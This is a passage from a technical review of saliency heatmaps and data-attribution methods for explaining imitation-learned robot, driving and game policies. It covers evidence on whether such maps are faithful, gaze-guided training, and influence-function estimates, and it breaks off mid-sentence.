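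Policies that predict several steps at once also make it harder to choose which outputs a heatmap should explain. In simulated tests, *AimBot* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had the VLA π0 predict 50 steps at a time, with seven numbers per step, but the robot carried out only the first five steps before the policy predicted again. A map for all 350 numbers would mostly explain movements that the robot never made. A map for the fifth step alone would avoid this, but it would explain the movement from an image that was four steps old when the robot made it.

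Diffusion policies and similar designs also start from random numbers, so they can produce different actions from the same image. An experimenter has to either use the same random numbers with and without the mask or average over many runs. Otherwise, some of the mask's apparent effect is due to chance.

### PilotNet

NVIDIA's PilotNet steers a car using images from a front-facing camera. NVIDIA trained it on single images paired with a human driver's steering command, and on artificial images showing the view from an off-centre car, paired with a command that would bring the car back. Five convolutional layers detect visual features at each location, then three more layers combine these features into a steering command.

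*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for making heatmaps from the activations of the convolutional layers. The method averages all the feature maps in each layer to get one map per layer. It enlarges the deepest map to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two, and repeats this until the result is the size of the input image. Because the maps are multiplied, a pixel is bright only if every layer responded strongly at that location. The method was fast enough to run on the test car's own computer.

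The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of other cars and the grass beside a road. Where a road had no painted lanes, they highlighted the parked cars along its edge. They did not highlight a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. In one image, they highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, a type that Bojarski and colleagues believed was not in the training data. The maps are plausible because a human driver would use the highlighted features.

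However, the calculation never uses the last three layers or the steering command. If someone replaced those layers with ones that always steered straight ahead, the heatmap would be the same. The heatmap therefore shows where the network detected features, but it can't show whether those features affected the steering.

Bojarski and colleagues therefore separated the bright regions, with a margin of 30 pixels, from the background in each of 200 images. They shifted the bright regions alone, the background alone or the whole image sideways, and measured the median change in steering. Shifting the bright regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background changed it much less.

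This is good evidence that the bright regions together contained most of what PilotNet used to steer, but it doesn't show which objects within them PilotNet used. If the lane markings and the parked cars moved together, PilotNet could have followed either. The 30-pixel margin also included some of their surroundings.

### How a network looks for taxi passengers

*xGAIL* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains a GAIL model of how taxi drivers in Shenzhen look for their next passenger. The data came from 17,877 taxis between July and September 2016 and include each taxi's GPS position about every 30 seconds and whether it was occupied. The researchers divided the city into 1,934 reachable cells and the day into five-minute intervals. At each decision, the policy network receives information on the 15 by 15 grid of cells around the taxi: the number of pickups, the volume and speed of traffic,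 the waiting time, and the distances to places such as stations and hospitals. It then chooses one of eight directions for the taxi or keeps it where it is.

These inputs are maps of a city, which the network processes like the colour channels of an image. Pan and colleagues explained the network in two ways. SpatialAM searches for the situation in which the policy is most likely to choose a given direction, and SpatialRISE scores each part of a situation by its effect on that choice.

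SpatialAM starts from an observation O and adjusts it step by step to increase

π(a | O) − λ · Dist(O, Ō)

where *a* is the chosen direction, Ō is the average observation in the drivers' data, Dist is the mean squared difference between the two, and λ controls how strongly the search favours realistic observations. In one example, the policy drove northeast with a probability of 0.30 in a real situation. A search without the second term raised this to 0.98, but the traffic map it produced looked nothing like a real one. With λ set to 98 or more, the probability was 0.41 and the map looked much more realistic.

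However, an average of many traffic maps isn't necessarily realistic, because it blends rush hour with the middle of the night. SpatialAM's observations also produced probabilities that were, on average across the different directions, 0.29 higher than the highest from any real observation. These observations may therefore exaggerate what the policy responds to.

SpatialRISE adapts the random masks to a city. It groups neighbouring cells using a statistic that detects clusters of high or low values, so that a market or a business district can form one region. Each mask keeps or hides whole regions, with a little random variation from cell to cell. Ordinary RISE produced large, vague areas on these maps, and hiding each cell independently produced only noise. Pan and colleagues checked the method by hiding the highest-scoring region in each of four kinds of input. This lowered the probability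 of the chosen direction more than when they swapped some of those regions for others.

The researchers applied both methods at two locations and concluded that drivers prefer areas with many pickups, such as Longhua Market in the evening, and avoid areas with heavy traffic and long waits, such as the one around Shenzhen North Railway Station. Drivers also avoid areas where traffic is fast. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that fast roads are often expressways with no pedestrians to pick up.

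The first conclusion is easy to believe, but the method gives only weak support for the other two. The observation SpatialAM found for driving northeast shows heavy traffic near the station, and SpatialRISE marks that area as important. Pan and colleagues infer that the traffic drives taxis away. But the search also pulls every observation towards the average one, so the traffic may be there because the station is usually busy. Comparing SpatialAM's map with the average map would have helped to separate these explanations. The effect of hiding a cell is also hard to interpret, because hiding pushes the cell's values towards zero, and zero pickups is itself information about a place.

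All three conclusions are also about a policy network that GAIL trained to behave like the drivers, but the researchers present what affects the network as what drivers think about. They didn't report asking any drivers. Zheng and colleagues instead criticize xGAIL for suiting only one problem and one kind of model, and for drawing general conclusions from a few extracted situations.

### Checking a learned reward

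Some methods learn a reward function from demonstrations and then train a policy to maximise it. A heatmap can show which pixels affect the predicted reward. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown and colleagues (2019) did this for eight Atari games. For each game, they ranked 12 demonstrations from a program at different stages of its training, and trained a network to predict higher rewards for the better ones. They covered the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't read them.

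They made what they called attention maps by perturbation, covering each three-by-three-pixel area with the background colour and recording the change in predicted reward. They did this for the frames with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, and concluded that the networks were learning relevant features. The table compares some of the maps with the scores of the policies trained on the same rewards.

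| Game | What the maps highlighted | Policy's score | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bricks, with some weight on the ball and paddle | 221.3 | 32 |
| Pong | Mainly the ball | −2.0 | −6 |
| Hero | The character, the maze and an explosion | 0 | 13,235 |
| Q*bert | Stairs, with no clear meaning | 32,345.8 | 800 |

The policy for Hero never scored a point, although its heatmap looks sensible. In Q*bert, the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration by using a trick that no demonstration contained, but its heatmap is hard to interpret. The network for Pong responded to the ball but had learned to prefer long games without a clear winner, which shows that a network can respond to the right object and still assign it the wrong value.

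### Heatmaps in recent robot research

Robotics papers now often use heatmaps to support a new design. Dai and colleagues drew lines and crosshairs on a robot's camera images to show where its gripper was pointing. They compared heatmaps of OpenVLA-OFT trained with and without these marks, using the attention weights from head 11 of layer 1. With the marks, the weights were more concentrated on the relevant objects, which they took as a sign of better spatial awareness. They gave no reason for choosing that head, and another head might have given a different result.

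The paper's other evidence is much stronger, and the heatmaps add little to it. Across three VLAs on a real robot, failures caused by a badly positioned grasp fell from 22 to 7. Putting the marks in random places in simulation lowered π0's success rate on long tasks from 91.0% to 77.4%, which shows that the policy was using the marks' positions.

*Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of condensing a camera image before it reaches the part of a policy that generates actions. One of them, spatial softmax, records where each visual feature appears instead of how strong it is. On three simulated tasks, it had the tidiest saliency maps and the highest average success rate, 90.0% against 81.1% for the next best. The researchers suggest that clean, localised maps are associated with better performance. But on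 a harder task, hanging up a tool, spatial softmax had the lowest success rate of the four (4.7%, against 7.3% to 8.7%), so its tidy maps on the easier tasks did not predict success on this one. The researchers attribute the low success rate to the loss of fine detail before the softmax.

*WorldGuide* (2026) infers more from attention. It shows attention weights concentrated on objects and target areas in two simulators, and presents them as an explanation of why the policy copes well with new scenes. But the weights alone can't show that, because a policy that had memorised where objects stand could also put most of its attention there.

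Other recent work uses the maps more carefully. *STAR* measures how much of the gradient falls on the object named in the task, which allows comparisons across many images instead of a few chosen ones. *See like a Robot* (2026), whose policy receives the three-dimensional position of each pixel, supplements its gradient maps with a masking experiment, in which hiding the positions of the robot and the target reduced success more than hiding the same number of pixels elsewhere. *GRAF-VLA* scores the words of the instruction and the robot's own position along with the image, which could help reveal a policy that ignores its instructions. *ActGaze* (2026) trains an extra component to predict which patches matter for the action and uses the predictions to guide the policy.

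### What a heatmap leaves out

Even an accurate heatmap shows only where in the image a policy is responding, not which property it responds to. If the area around a bottle of salad dressing is bright, the policy could be responding to the bottle's shape, colour, label or position. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a policy told to pick up the dressing picked up a can of soup that stood in the same place. A heatmap of the original scene might have highlighted the bottle, suggesting that the policy worked as intended.

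Altering the image in different ways can help show which properties of an object a policy responds to. Blurring the object tests whether its details matter, hiding it tests whether its presence matters, and moving it tests whether its position matters. That is why Bojarski and colleagues' shifting experiment revealed more than their heatmaps did. A map made with only one of these changes can't distinguish the properties, and a gradient map doesn't correspond to any of the changes.

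Heatmaps can't highlight influences that have no location in the image. Xing and colleagues' robot chose which bag to move based on which camera had filmed the scene. Every pixel differs between two viewpoints, so there is no particular spot to highlight, and the heatmap would most likely show the bag the robot is reaching for. A heatmap also can't highlight the absence of a pedestrian, which may be why a car keeps driving.

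Most heatmaps also omit the direction of an effect. Greydanus and colleagues' score is a squared difference, so a region that makes a car brake and one that makes it accelerate can look the same. Showing what would have changed the action takes a different kind of explanation, such as counterfactual states, which are altered versions of a situation that would have made the policy act differently. Saulières treats these separately from saliency maps.

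Finally, making a heatmap requires only the trained network and an image, not the training data. A bright spot on the dashboard light would show that a policy relies on the light, but not which recordings led it to do so. Zheng and colleagues look for such recordings by masking frames of the demonstrations instead of pixels.

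## Tests of whether heatmaps show what drives the action

People tend to judge a heatmap by whether it highlights what they themselves would look at. A faithful heatmap of the policy that brakes in response to its dashboard light would therefore look wrong to most of them.

Some formal tests also favour heatmaps that match human judgement. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues report results on this test but warn that it measures agreement with people. If a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a map that correctly highlights the road scores a miss when its brightest pixel falls outside the box.

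A convincing map may not depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared common saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The two looked strikingly similar, although an edge detector uses no network or training data. Objects have edges, so an edge map will often highlight the object that a person expects to matter.

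### Randomising the network

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, one layer after another, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the new map with the original.

Plain gradient maps changed when layers of the network were randomized, as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which weights the features in the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced the same maps no matter how many layers were random.

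Some methods gave mixed results. One of them, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the pixel values. After several layers were randomised, the bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the map, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched those in the original map. The bird stayed recognisable because of the multiplication by pixel values. A black pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the gradient is, and a white digit on a black background stays visible even when the gradient is pure noise.

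In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an image. The equivalent for a cloned policy would be to shuffle the demonstrator's actions among the observations.

These tests can rule a method out, but passing them is weak evidence for it, because a map computed from the weights by a meaningless formula would also pass. Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed. PilotNet's heatmaps would fail the first steps of the layer-by-layer test, because they are calculated without using the network's last three layers.

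### Deleting and inserting pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of their heatmap scores, highest first, and plots the network's output as pixels are removed. If the map is right, the output should fall quickly and leave a small area under the curve. Their insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

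The imaginary driving policy from the previous section, which brakes mainly for the dashboard light, illustrates the scores. It brakes with a probability of 0.9 when the light, the pedestrian and the tree are all visible. One map ranks the light first, then the pedestrian, then the tree. Deleting them one at a time in that order gives probabilities of 0.9 before any deletion, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Another map ranks the pedestrian first and the light second, which gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1.

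| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Light first | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Pedestrian first | 0.50 | 0.57 |

For this policy, both tests correctly give the better score to the map that most people would reject. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applies the tests to models that output a quantity instead of a probability, such as a policy that outputs a steering angle.

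An image with missing pixels looks like nothing in the training data, so a classifier may misclassify it. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that it might classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. They use a blurred background for insertion to reduce this problem. For deletion, they fill the pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

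Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much distribution shift affects deletion tests. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs. An existing classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way still reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from distribution shift. A fall in the output after deleting bright pixels may therefore be weak evidence that those pixels mattered.

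### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It makes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The better the map, the more the new network's accuracy should fall. The researchers trained five networks for each combination of saliency method and share of pixels removed, and used a random ranking of pixels and an edge filter as controls, neither of which depends on the network.

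Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squares of the maps, and the other takes the variance of the maps. Averaging the maps without squaring them didn't help.

However, a good ROAR score may depend little on the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half the pixels from photographs of birds without using any network. A retrained classifier was right 71% of the time after they removed scattered pixels but only 28% of the time after they removed one random rectangle, because neighbouring pixels can fill in for scattered gaps but not for a missing block. ROAR would therefore rate the random rectangle as far more informative than the scattered pixels.

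Blurring a saliency map makes its bright regions blockier. It can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out another flaw in ROAR. The retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, for example by recognizing a bird from the shape of the gap.

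ROAR has a more basic problem with causal confusion, because it measures what a network could learn from the data rather than what the original network did learn. Suppose a faithful map highlights the dashboard light, and an experimenter covers the light in every recording and retrains. The new policy can learn to brake for the pedestrian and will match the demonstrator about as well as before. ROAR would then score the map as poor, even though the map was right about the original policy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, so they remove pixels in several stages. This helps detect redundancy but doesn't show which of the redundant features the original network used.

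Zheng and colleagues mask frames of the demonstrations instead of pixels, but they still think retraining suits imitation learning. A policy's score is its return in an environment, and they consider it improper to train one policy and then feed it observations with fixed masks.

### Changing the scene

An experimenter can avoid unnatural images by changing the scene itself. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this to check researchers' interpretations of saliency maps. They first reviewed 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that relied on such maps. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver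 but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then trained agents by reinforcement learning on two Atari games, using versions that let the researchers move objects directly. In Breakout, the player knocks out bricks with a ball and can send it behind the wall by opening a tunnel. Saliency maps were bright around the tunnel, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the claim is right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. But the bright area faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to one side and grew stronger when they shifted them to the other, and mirroring the whole scene didn't mirror the map, so the agent's response depended on where the tunnel was.

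In heatmaps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the reward the agent earned, mostly because it died earlier, so the score did matter, as the maps suggested. But the maps looked much the same throughout, and changes in brightness had little relation to changes in reward (correlations of 0.041 to 0.274), so the maps didn't show how the agent used the score.

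Enemies in Amidar also seemed to become brighter in the heatmaps as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent was watching for danger. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their brightness.

The Breakout experiments mostly discredit people's interpretation of the saliency maps, not the maps themselves. A map may correctly show that some pixels near a tunnel affect the action without supporting the claim that the agent has a general concept of tunnels. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and experiments to test them.

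None of this evidence comes from cloned policies. Adebayo's and Hooker's groups tested image classifiers, and Atrey's group tested agents that learned from rewards. The faults in the methods should carry over, because guided backpropagation and ROAR do the same calculations whatever the network was trained on. The findings about tunnels and enemies may not, since a cloned policy learns from a demonstrator who may well have aimed at tunnels. The procedure of moving an object carries over best. It is as informative for a robot arm as for a game, but slower on a real robot because someone has to rearrange the table by hand.

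### Maps of cloned robot policies

In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies on human demonstrations and made saliency maps for a task in which a robot arm picks up a nut and fits it over a peg. While the arm reached for the nut, the front camera's map highlighted the general area around the gripper and the nut. Once the arm was lifting the nut, the highlighted area moved away from it. During insertion, the front camera's map missed both the nut and the peg, but the wrist camera's map highlighted the peg and the hole.

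These maps came from a policy with memory. Maps from a policy that used only the current observation were easier for people to interpret. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that policies combine camera images with the arm's position and past observations, so they need less from any one image. Another plausible explanation is that a policy with memory partly repeats its earlier movements. The comparison rests on example images. The maps also score each pixel by its effect on the visual features, not on the action, and later layers may ignore some of those features.

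The researchers made the maps in order to use them in training. Their method, RoboSaGA, blends each camera image *x* with an unrelated picture x₀ according to the saliency map *s*:

x* = s ⊙ x + (1 − s) ⊙ x₀

Most of the original image remains where the heatmap is bright, and an unrelated picture replaces it where the heatmap is dark. The policy therefore learns to act correctly while the parts of the scene that the heatmap marks as unimportant change. If the heatmaps were badly wrong, the replacement would erase the information the policy needed.

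In simulation, new backgrounds and extra objects reduced the success rate of ordinary policies by 60 percentage points on average. Blending in unrelated pictures by the same amount at every pixel cut the drop to 24 points, and RoboSaGA cut it to 14. On a real robot, the drops were 71, 18 and 5 points. The maps therefore contained something useful, but most of the improvement came from blending, even without them.

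### Training a policy to match a map

Some researchers train the policy to match a heatmap and see whether the policy then behaves differently, rather than testing whether a heatmap matches the policy.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker to record where people looked while playing 15 Atari games and driving in the CARLA simulator. For each frame, it turned the gaze into a map *g* by placing a soft spot where the person was looking. It added fainter, wider spots where the person looked shortly before and after, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things before acting on them.

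The policy's convolutional layers turn an observation *o* into a grid of features ψ(o). A fixed calculation φ averages the absolute size of the features at each location, rescales the averages to add up to 1 and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Training minimises

L = L_BC + λ · average of ‖φ(ψ(o)) − g‖²

where L_BC is the usual behaviour cloning error and λ sets how much the gaze matters. Features that are strong where the person wasn't looking now add to the error. The policy needs no gaze data once training is over.

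The argument for this loss assumes that irrelevant things don't affect where the demonstrator looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that people do get distracted, and say that the method isn't designed for copycat behaviour, where the misleading information comes from earlier frames.

GABRIL improved on plain cloning by 13.0% on average on the ordinary games, and by 27.1% on versions that displayed the player's previous action, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. GABRIL also raised the driving score by about 8%.

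Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, replaced the eye tracker with a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. The model receives sample frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear. A separate detector finds and tracks those objects. The vision-language model then sees a frame together with the demonstrator's action and picks out the objects that matter for it. Soft spots around those objects, including fainter ones for the four previous frames, make up the map. The training loss is

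L = L_BC + λ ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ(o)²‖

which penalises strong features outside the highlighted areas but, unlike GABRIL's loss, doesn't require any inside them. A feature with the value 3 enters the penalty as 9 where the map is 0, but only as 0.9 where the map is 0.9.

In CARLA, this raised the average driving score from 47.83 to 62.36 on routes from the training data and from 12.20 to 30.17 on new routes. It also scored about two points higher than the best method that used human gaze, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

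The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with 100 demonstrations for each version of each task. The confounded versions had irrelevant objects in the background.

| Task | AutoFocus-IL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a carrot | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Lift a carrot, confounded | 7/10 | 1/10 |
| Pull a pot | 8/10 | 2/10 |
| Pull a pot, confounded | 6/10 | 0/10 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between 7 and 5 could easily be due to chance, but the larger gaps on the confounded tasks are unlikely to be.

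### What the gains prove about the maps

Each comparison used the same demonstrations and changed only the training loss, so the gains are good evidence that discouraging features outside certain regions changes how a policy behaves. They also make it more likely that the policies trained with plain cloning relied on the wrong parts of the image.

They are much weaker evidence that the finished policy's own map is faithful. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show that their driving policy's map highlights a bicycle and oncoming cars at a junction, and offer this as an explanation of its decisions. But the training loss rewards maps that look like human gaze, so it would produce such a map whether or not the later layers used the highlighted features. A weak feature outside the bright area can still carry simple information, such as the previous action.

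The game scores suggest that this happened. Averaged over the 15 games, displaying the previous action lowered plain cloning's score by about 30% and GABRIL's by about 22%. In Demon Attack, GABRIL's score fell from 1,122.7 to 436.7. The policies trained on gaze did better overall, but their average percentage drop was still about three-quarters of plain cloning's, even though a human player would ignore the displayed action. AutoFocus-IL's driving score on familiar routes also fell, from 62.36 to 44.73, when icons on the screen displayed the previous action.

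The gains also don't prove that the maps mark the right objects. A penalty on features might help a policy trained on few demonstrations even if the maps were partly wrong, and training with maps from the wrong frames could test this. One of Gong and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the benefit doesn't depend only on which objects are marked. When they left out the fainter spots from previous frames, most of the benefit disappeared. The driving score on familiar routes was 49.83, barely above plain cloning, even though the maps still highlighted the important objects the detector had found in the current frame.

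The same caution applies to VLAs. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) trained a VLA's attention weights to match the output of a network that predicts human gaze. Success on one group of LIBERO tasks rose from 85.9% to 95.5%, and they argue that the resulting attention maps make the robot easier to trust. However, their loss shapes the attention between the instruction and the image. The part of the network that produces actions can use any image patch directly, so the map may omit some of what determines the movement. A policy can also do well on the standard LIBERO tasks by remembering where objects are.

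### Letting a user correct the map

A more direct test is to change a trained policy's map without changing the image. The policy in *GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026) allows this. For each camera image, one network predicts a few key points, such as the end of a cable and the base of a pole. Another network generates the robot's actions from these points and the positions of the arm's joints, without directly receiving the rest of the image. If a point is in the wrong place at the start of a rollout, a user can click on the correct location, and tracking software follows it from then on.

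The researchers trained the policy on 30 teleoperated demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Condition | Ordinary diffusion policy | Predicted points | Corrected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 67.8 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| New object positions | 45.6 | 55.6 | 70.0 |
| Cluttered tabletop pattern | 54.4 | 45.6 | 76.7 |
| Both changes | 28.9 | 34.4 | 67.8 |

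The correction changed only the points, so the improvement shows that the points affect the actions. If moving a point makes a failed attempt succeed, the error was in where the policy acted rather than in what it did.

Even so, the policy may use more than the points shown on the screen. In the version above, the network represents each point as a long list of numbers and calculates the two screen coordinates from it. The list could also carry other information about the image. Murooka and colleagues had to train the policy on a random mixture of predicted and corrected points to make corrections work. Without that step, the policy succeeded in 81.1% of familiar rollouts when left alone but only 25.5% when a user supplied the correct points. That policy depended on something else in the list, even though the displayed points would have looked like a good explanation of it.

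Another version passes on only the coordinates. The points are the only information from the image that can reach the action, so the display is faithful by design. This reduced performance little or not at all. With corrections, the policy succeeded in 87.8% of familiar rollouts and 63.3% of rollouts with both changes. But the network that finds the points is still unexplained, and it could locate the pole by its shape or by a mark on the table beside it. The method also works only when someone can say in advance which few points matter.

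## Tracing behaviour back to particular demonstrations

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, which a heatmap can't show. An engineer who knows which demonstrations led to a mistake can watch them, delete them or record better ones.

The obvious way to test how a demonstration affects a policy is to delete it, retrain the policy and see what changes. Testing each of 200 demonstrations this way takes 200 more training runs, and the effect of one demonstration may be smaller than the random variation between runs. Researchers therefore either delete many parts of the data at once or estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining.

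### Masking frames and retraining

Zheng and colleagues' method, R2RISE, treats the whole set of demonstrations as a single image, in which each row is a demonstration and each pixel is a frame. It then adapts the random masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used on real images. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random mask that keeps some frames and removes the rest.
2. Train a new policy, from random starting weights, on the frames that remain.
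3. Run the policy in its environment several times and average the returns.
4. Add that average to the score of every frame the mask kept.

After N masks, the score of frame λ follows the same formula as for pixels, with the policy's return in place of the network's output:

S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ R(πᵢ) · mᵢ(λ)

where R(πᵢ) is the average return of the policy trained with mask *i*, mᵢ(λ) is 1 if that mask kept the frame and 0 if it didn't, and E[M] is the share of frames that the masks keep. The score is roughly the average return of the policies that trained on the frame.

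Suppose the demonstrations consist of three blocks, A, B and C, and each mask keeps two of them.

| Blocks kept | Return |
|---|---|
| A and B | 8 |
| A and C | 6 |
| B and C | 1 |

A's score is (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, B's is (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5 and C's is (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5.

The ranking is sensible, but the scores don't measure how much each block contributed. Most of C's 3.5 points come from the mask that paired it with A. If each block adds a fixed amount to the return, then A + B = 8, A + C = 6 and B + C = 1. Solving these equations gives A = 6.5, B = 1.5 and C = −0.5, so C slightly lowers the return.

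### Results in Atari games

Zheng and colleagues tested R2RISE on Breakout and on BeamRider, a shooting game. The 20 demonstrations, each 1,000 frames long, came from a program trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, not from people. The masks kept or removed frames in snippets of ten, so each map has 2,000 cells. Each mask removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data, and the researchers trained 500 policies at each level.

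The choice of frames seems to matter. Zheng and colleagues trained ten behaviour cloning policies for Breakout, each with a different mask that removed the same amount of data. The policies' average returns ranged from 4.2 to 25.8, while a policy trained on all the data scored 15.6. But they trained only one policy per mask, so luck in training probably explains part of the spread.

Chance is a bigger problem for single snippets. Suppose returns vary from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 6 points. At the 50% level, about 250 of the 500 policies train on any given snippet, so its average return is uncertain by about 6 / √250 ≈ 0.4 points. If all 2,000 snippets contributed equally to a score of 15.6, each would add less than 0.01 points. One bright cell in the map is therefore weak evidence that its snippet matters. In the published maps, the important snippets are scattered along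 the recordings with no visible pattern.

The scores are more informative for large groups of snippets, since policies trained on the highest-rated snippets did better than those trained on the lowest-rated when data were scarce. In Breakout, this advantage disappeared once the policies received more than about 60% of the data, partly because the two sets must overlap at that size. In BeamRider, the gap widened towards the end.

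Maps made with one training method also worked for another. Zheng and colleagues trained GAIL policies on the frames that a behaviour cloning map rated highest. These did about as well as GAIL policies trained on frames from GAIL's own map, and both did better than policies trained on random frames, so someone could make the map with a quick method and use it for a slow one. But this suggests the scores describe the recordings and the game more than any particular network. Like ROAR, R2RISE trains new networks, so it can't show what one finished policy relies on.

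The experiments also couldn't show whether R2RISE would expose a misleading feature. To prevent causal confusion, the researchers covered the on-screen indicators, such as the score, before training.

The main practical limit is training time. If one policy takes ten hours to train, training one for each of 100 masks takes 1,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues say that the method isn't practical for models that need days of training.

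### Importance or scarcity

A frame can get a low score because the policy doesn't need it or because other frames show the same thing. Suppose the demonstrations from the earlier example also contain an exact copy of A, and each mask now removes only one of the four blocks. A policy that trains on A or its copy scores 8 if it also trains on B, with or without C, and 6 if it also trains on C but not B.

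| Block removed | Return |
|---|---|
| A | 8 |
| Copy of A | 8 |
| B | 6 |
| C | 8 |

B now scores 8, while A, its copy and C all score about 7.3. A looks no more useful than C, although a policy trained on neither A nor its copy scores only 1. Using several masking levels helps because heavier masks would often remove both A and its copy, revealing that A matters.

Real demonstrations contain a lot of repetition. A training set might contain 200 ordinary grasps and three recoveries from a dropped can. Each recovery could score higher than any single grasp, even though the robot would be useless without the grasps. A high score therefore means that a frame is hard to replace, not necessarily that it is central to the task.

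### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate what would happen if an example had more or less weight in training, using only the finished network. Suppose an example *z* gets a tiny extra weight ε. The network's weights θ then shift slightly, and so does any quantity *f* that depends on them, such as the error on a test example. As Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) write in *CUPID*, the rate of change is

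Influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The last term, ∇ℓ(z; θ), is the gradient of the example's loss. It gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error on *z* fastest, and the formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights the opposite way. H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the total training error curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse converts the gradient into the shift in the weights that the example causes, which is small in directions where a shift would greatly increase the error on the other examples. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) then gives the resulting change in *f*.

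Removing one of *n* examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

For example, suppose a policy has a single weight θ, the height in centimetres at which the gripper closes. Three demonstrators closed it at 2, 4 and 9 cm. With the loss ½(a − θ)², training sets θ to the average, 5. To find the third demonstration's influence on the height, we use f = θ, whose gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient of the example's loss is 5 − 9 = −4. The influence is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4, and removing the demonstration should change the height by −4/3, to about 3.7 cm.

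Retraining on the other two demonstrations gives 3 cm. The estimate is too small because it is accurate only for tiny changes to the data, and this change removes a third of it. With 100 demonstrations and the same average, the estimate would be −0.0400 cm and the true change −0.0404 cm.

The Hessian is the part of the formula that takes the most computation. For a network with 24 million weights, it would have 576 trillion entries, so researchers approximate it. Agia and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections and build an approximate Hessian from the compressed gradients.

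### From prediction error to success

To use the formula, one must choose a quantity to explain. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses the error on validation data to choose robot demonstrations. This error is easy to compute, but Mandlekar and colleagues found that it predicts a policy's performance poorly.

Agia and colleagues' method, CUPID, estimates each demonstration's influence on the policy's expected return instead. The return depends on how the robot and the objects move, and there is usually no formula for that. CUPID avoids the problem with a standard result from reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to estimate the gradient of the expected return from rollouts and the probabilities of the actions in them. The influence of a demonstration ξ becomes

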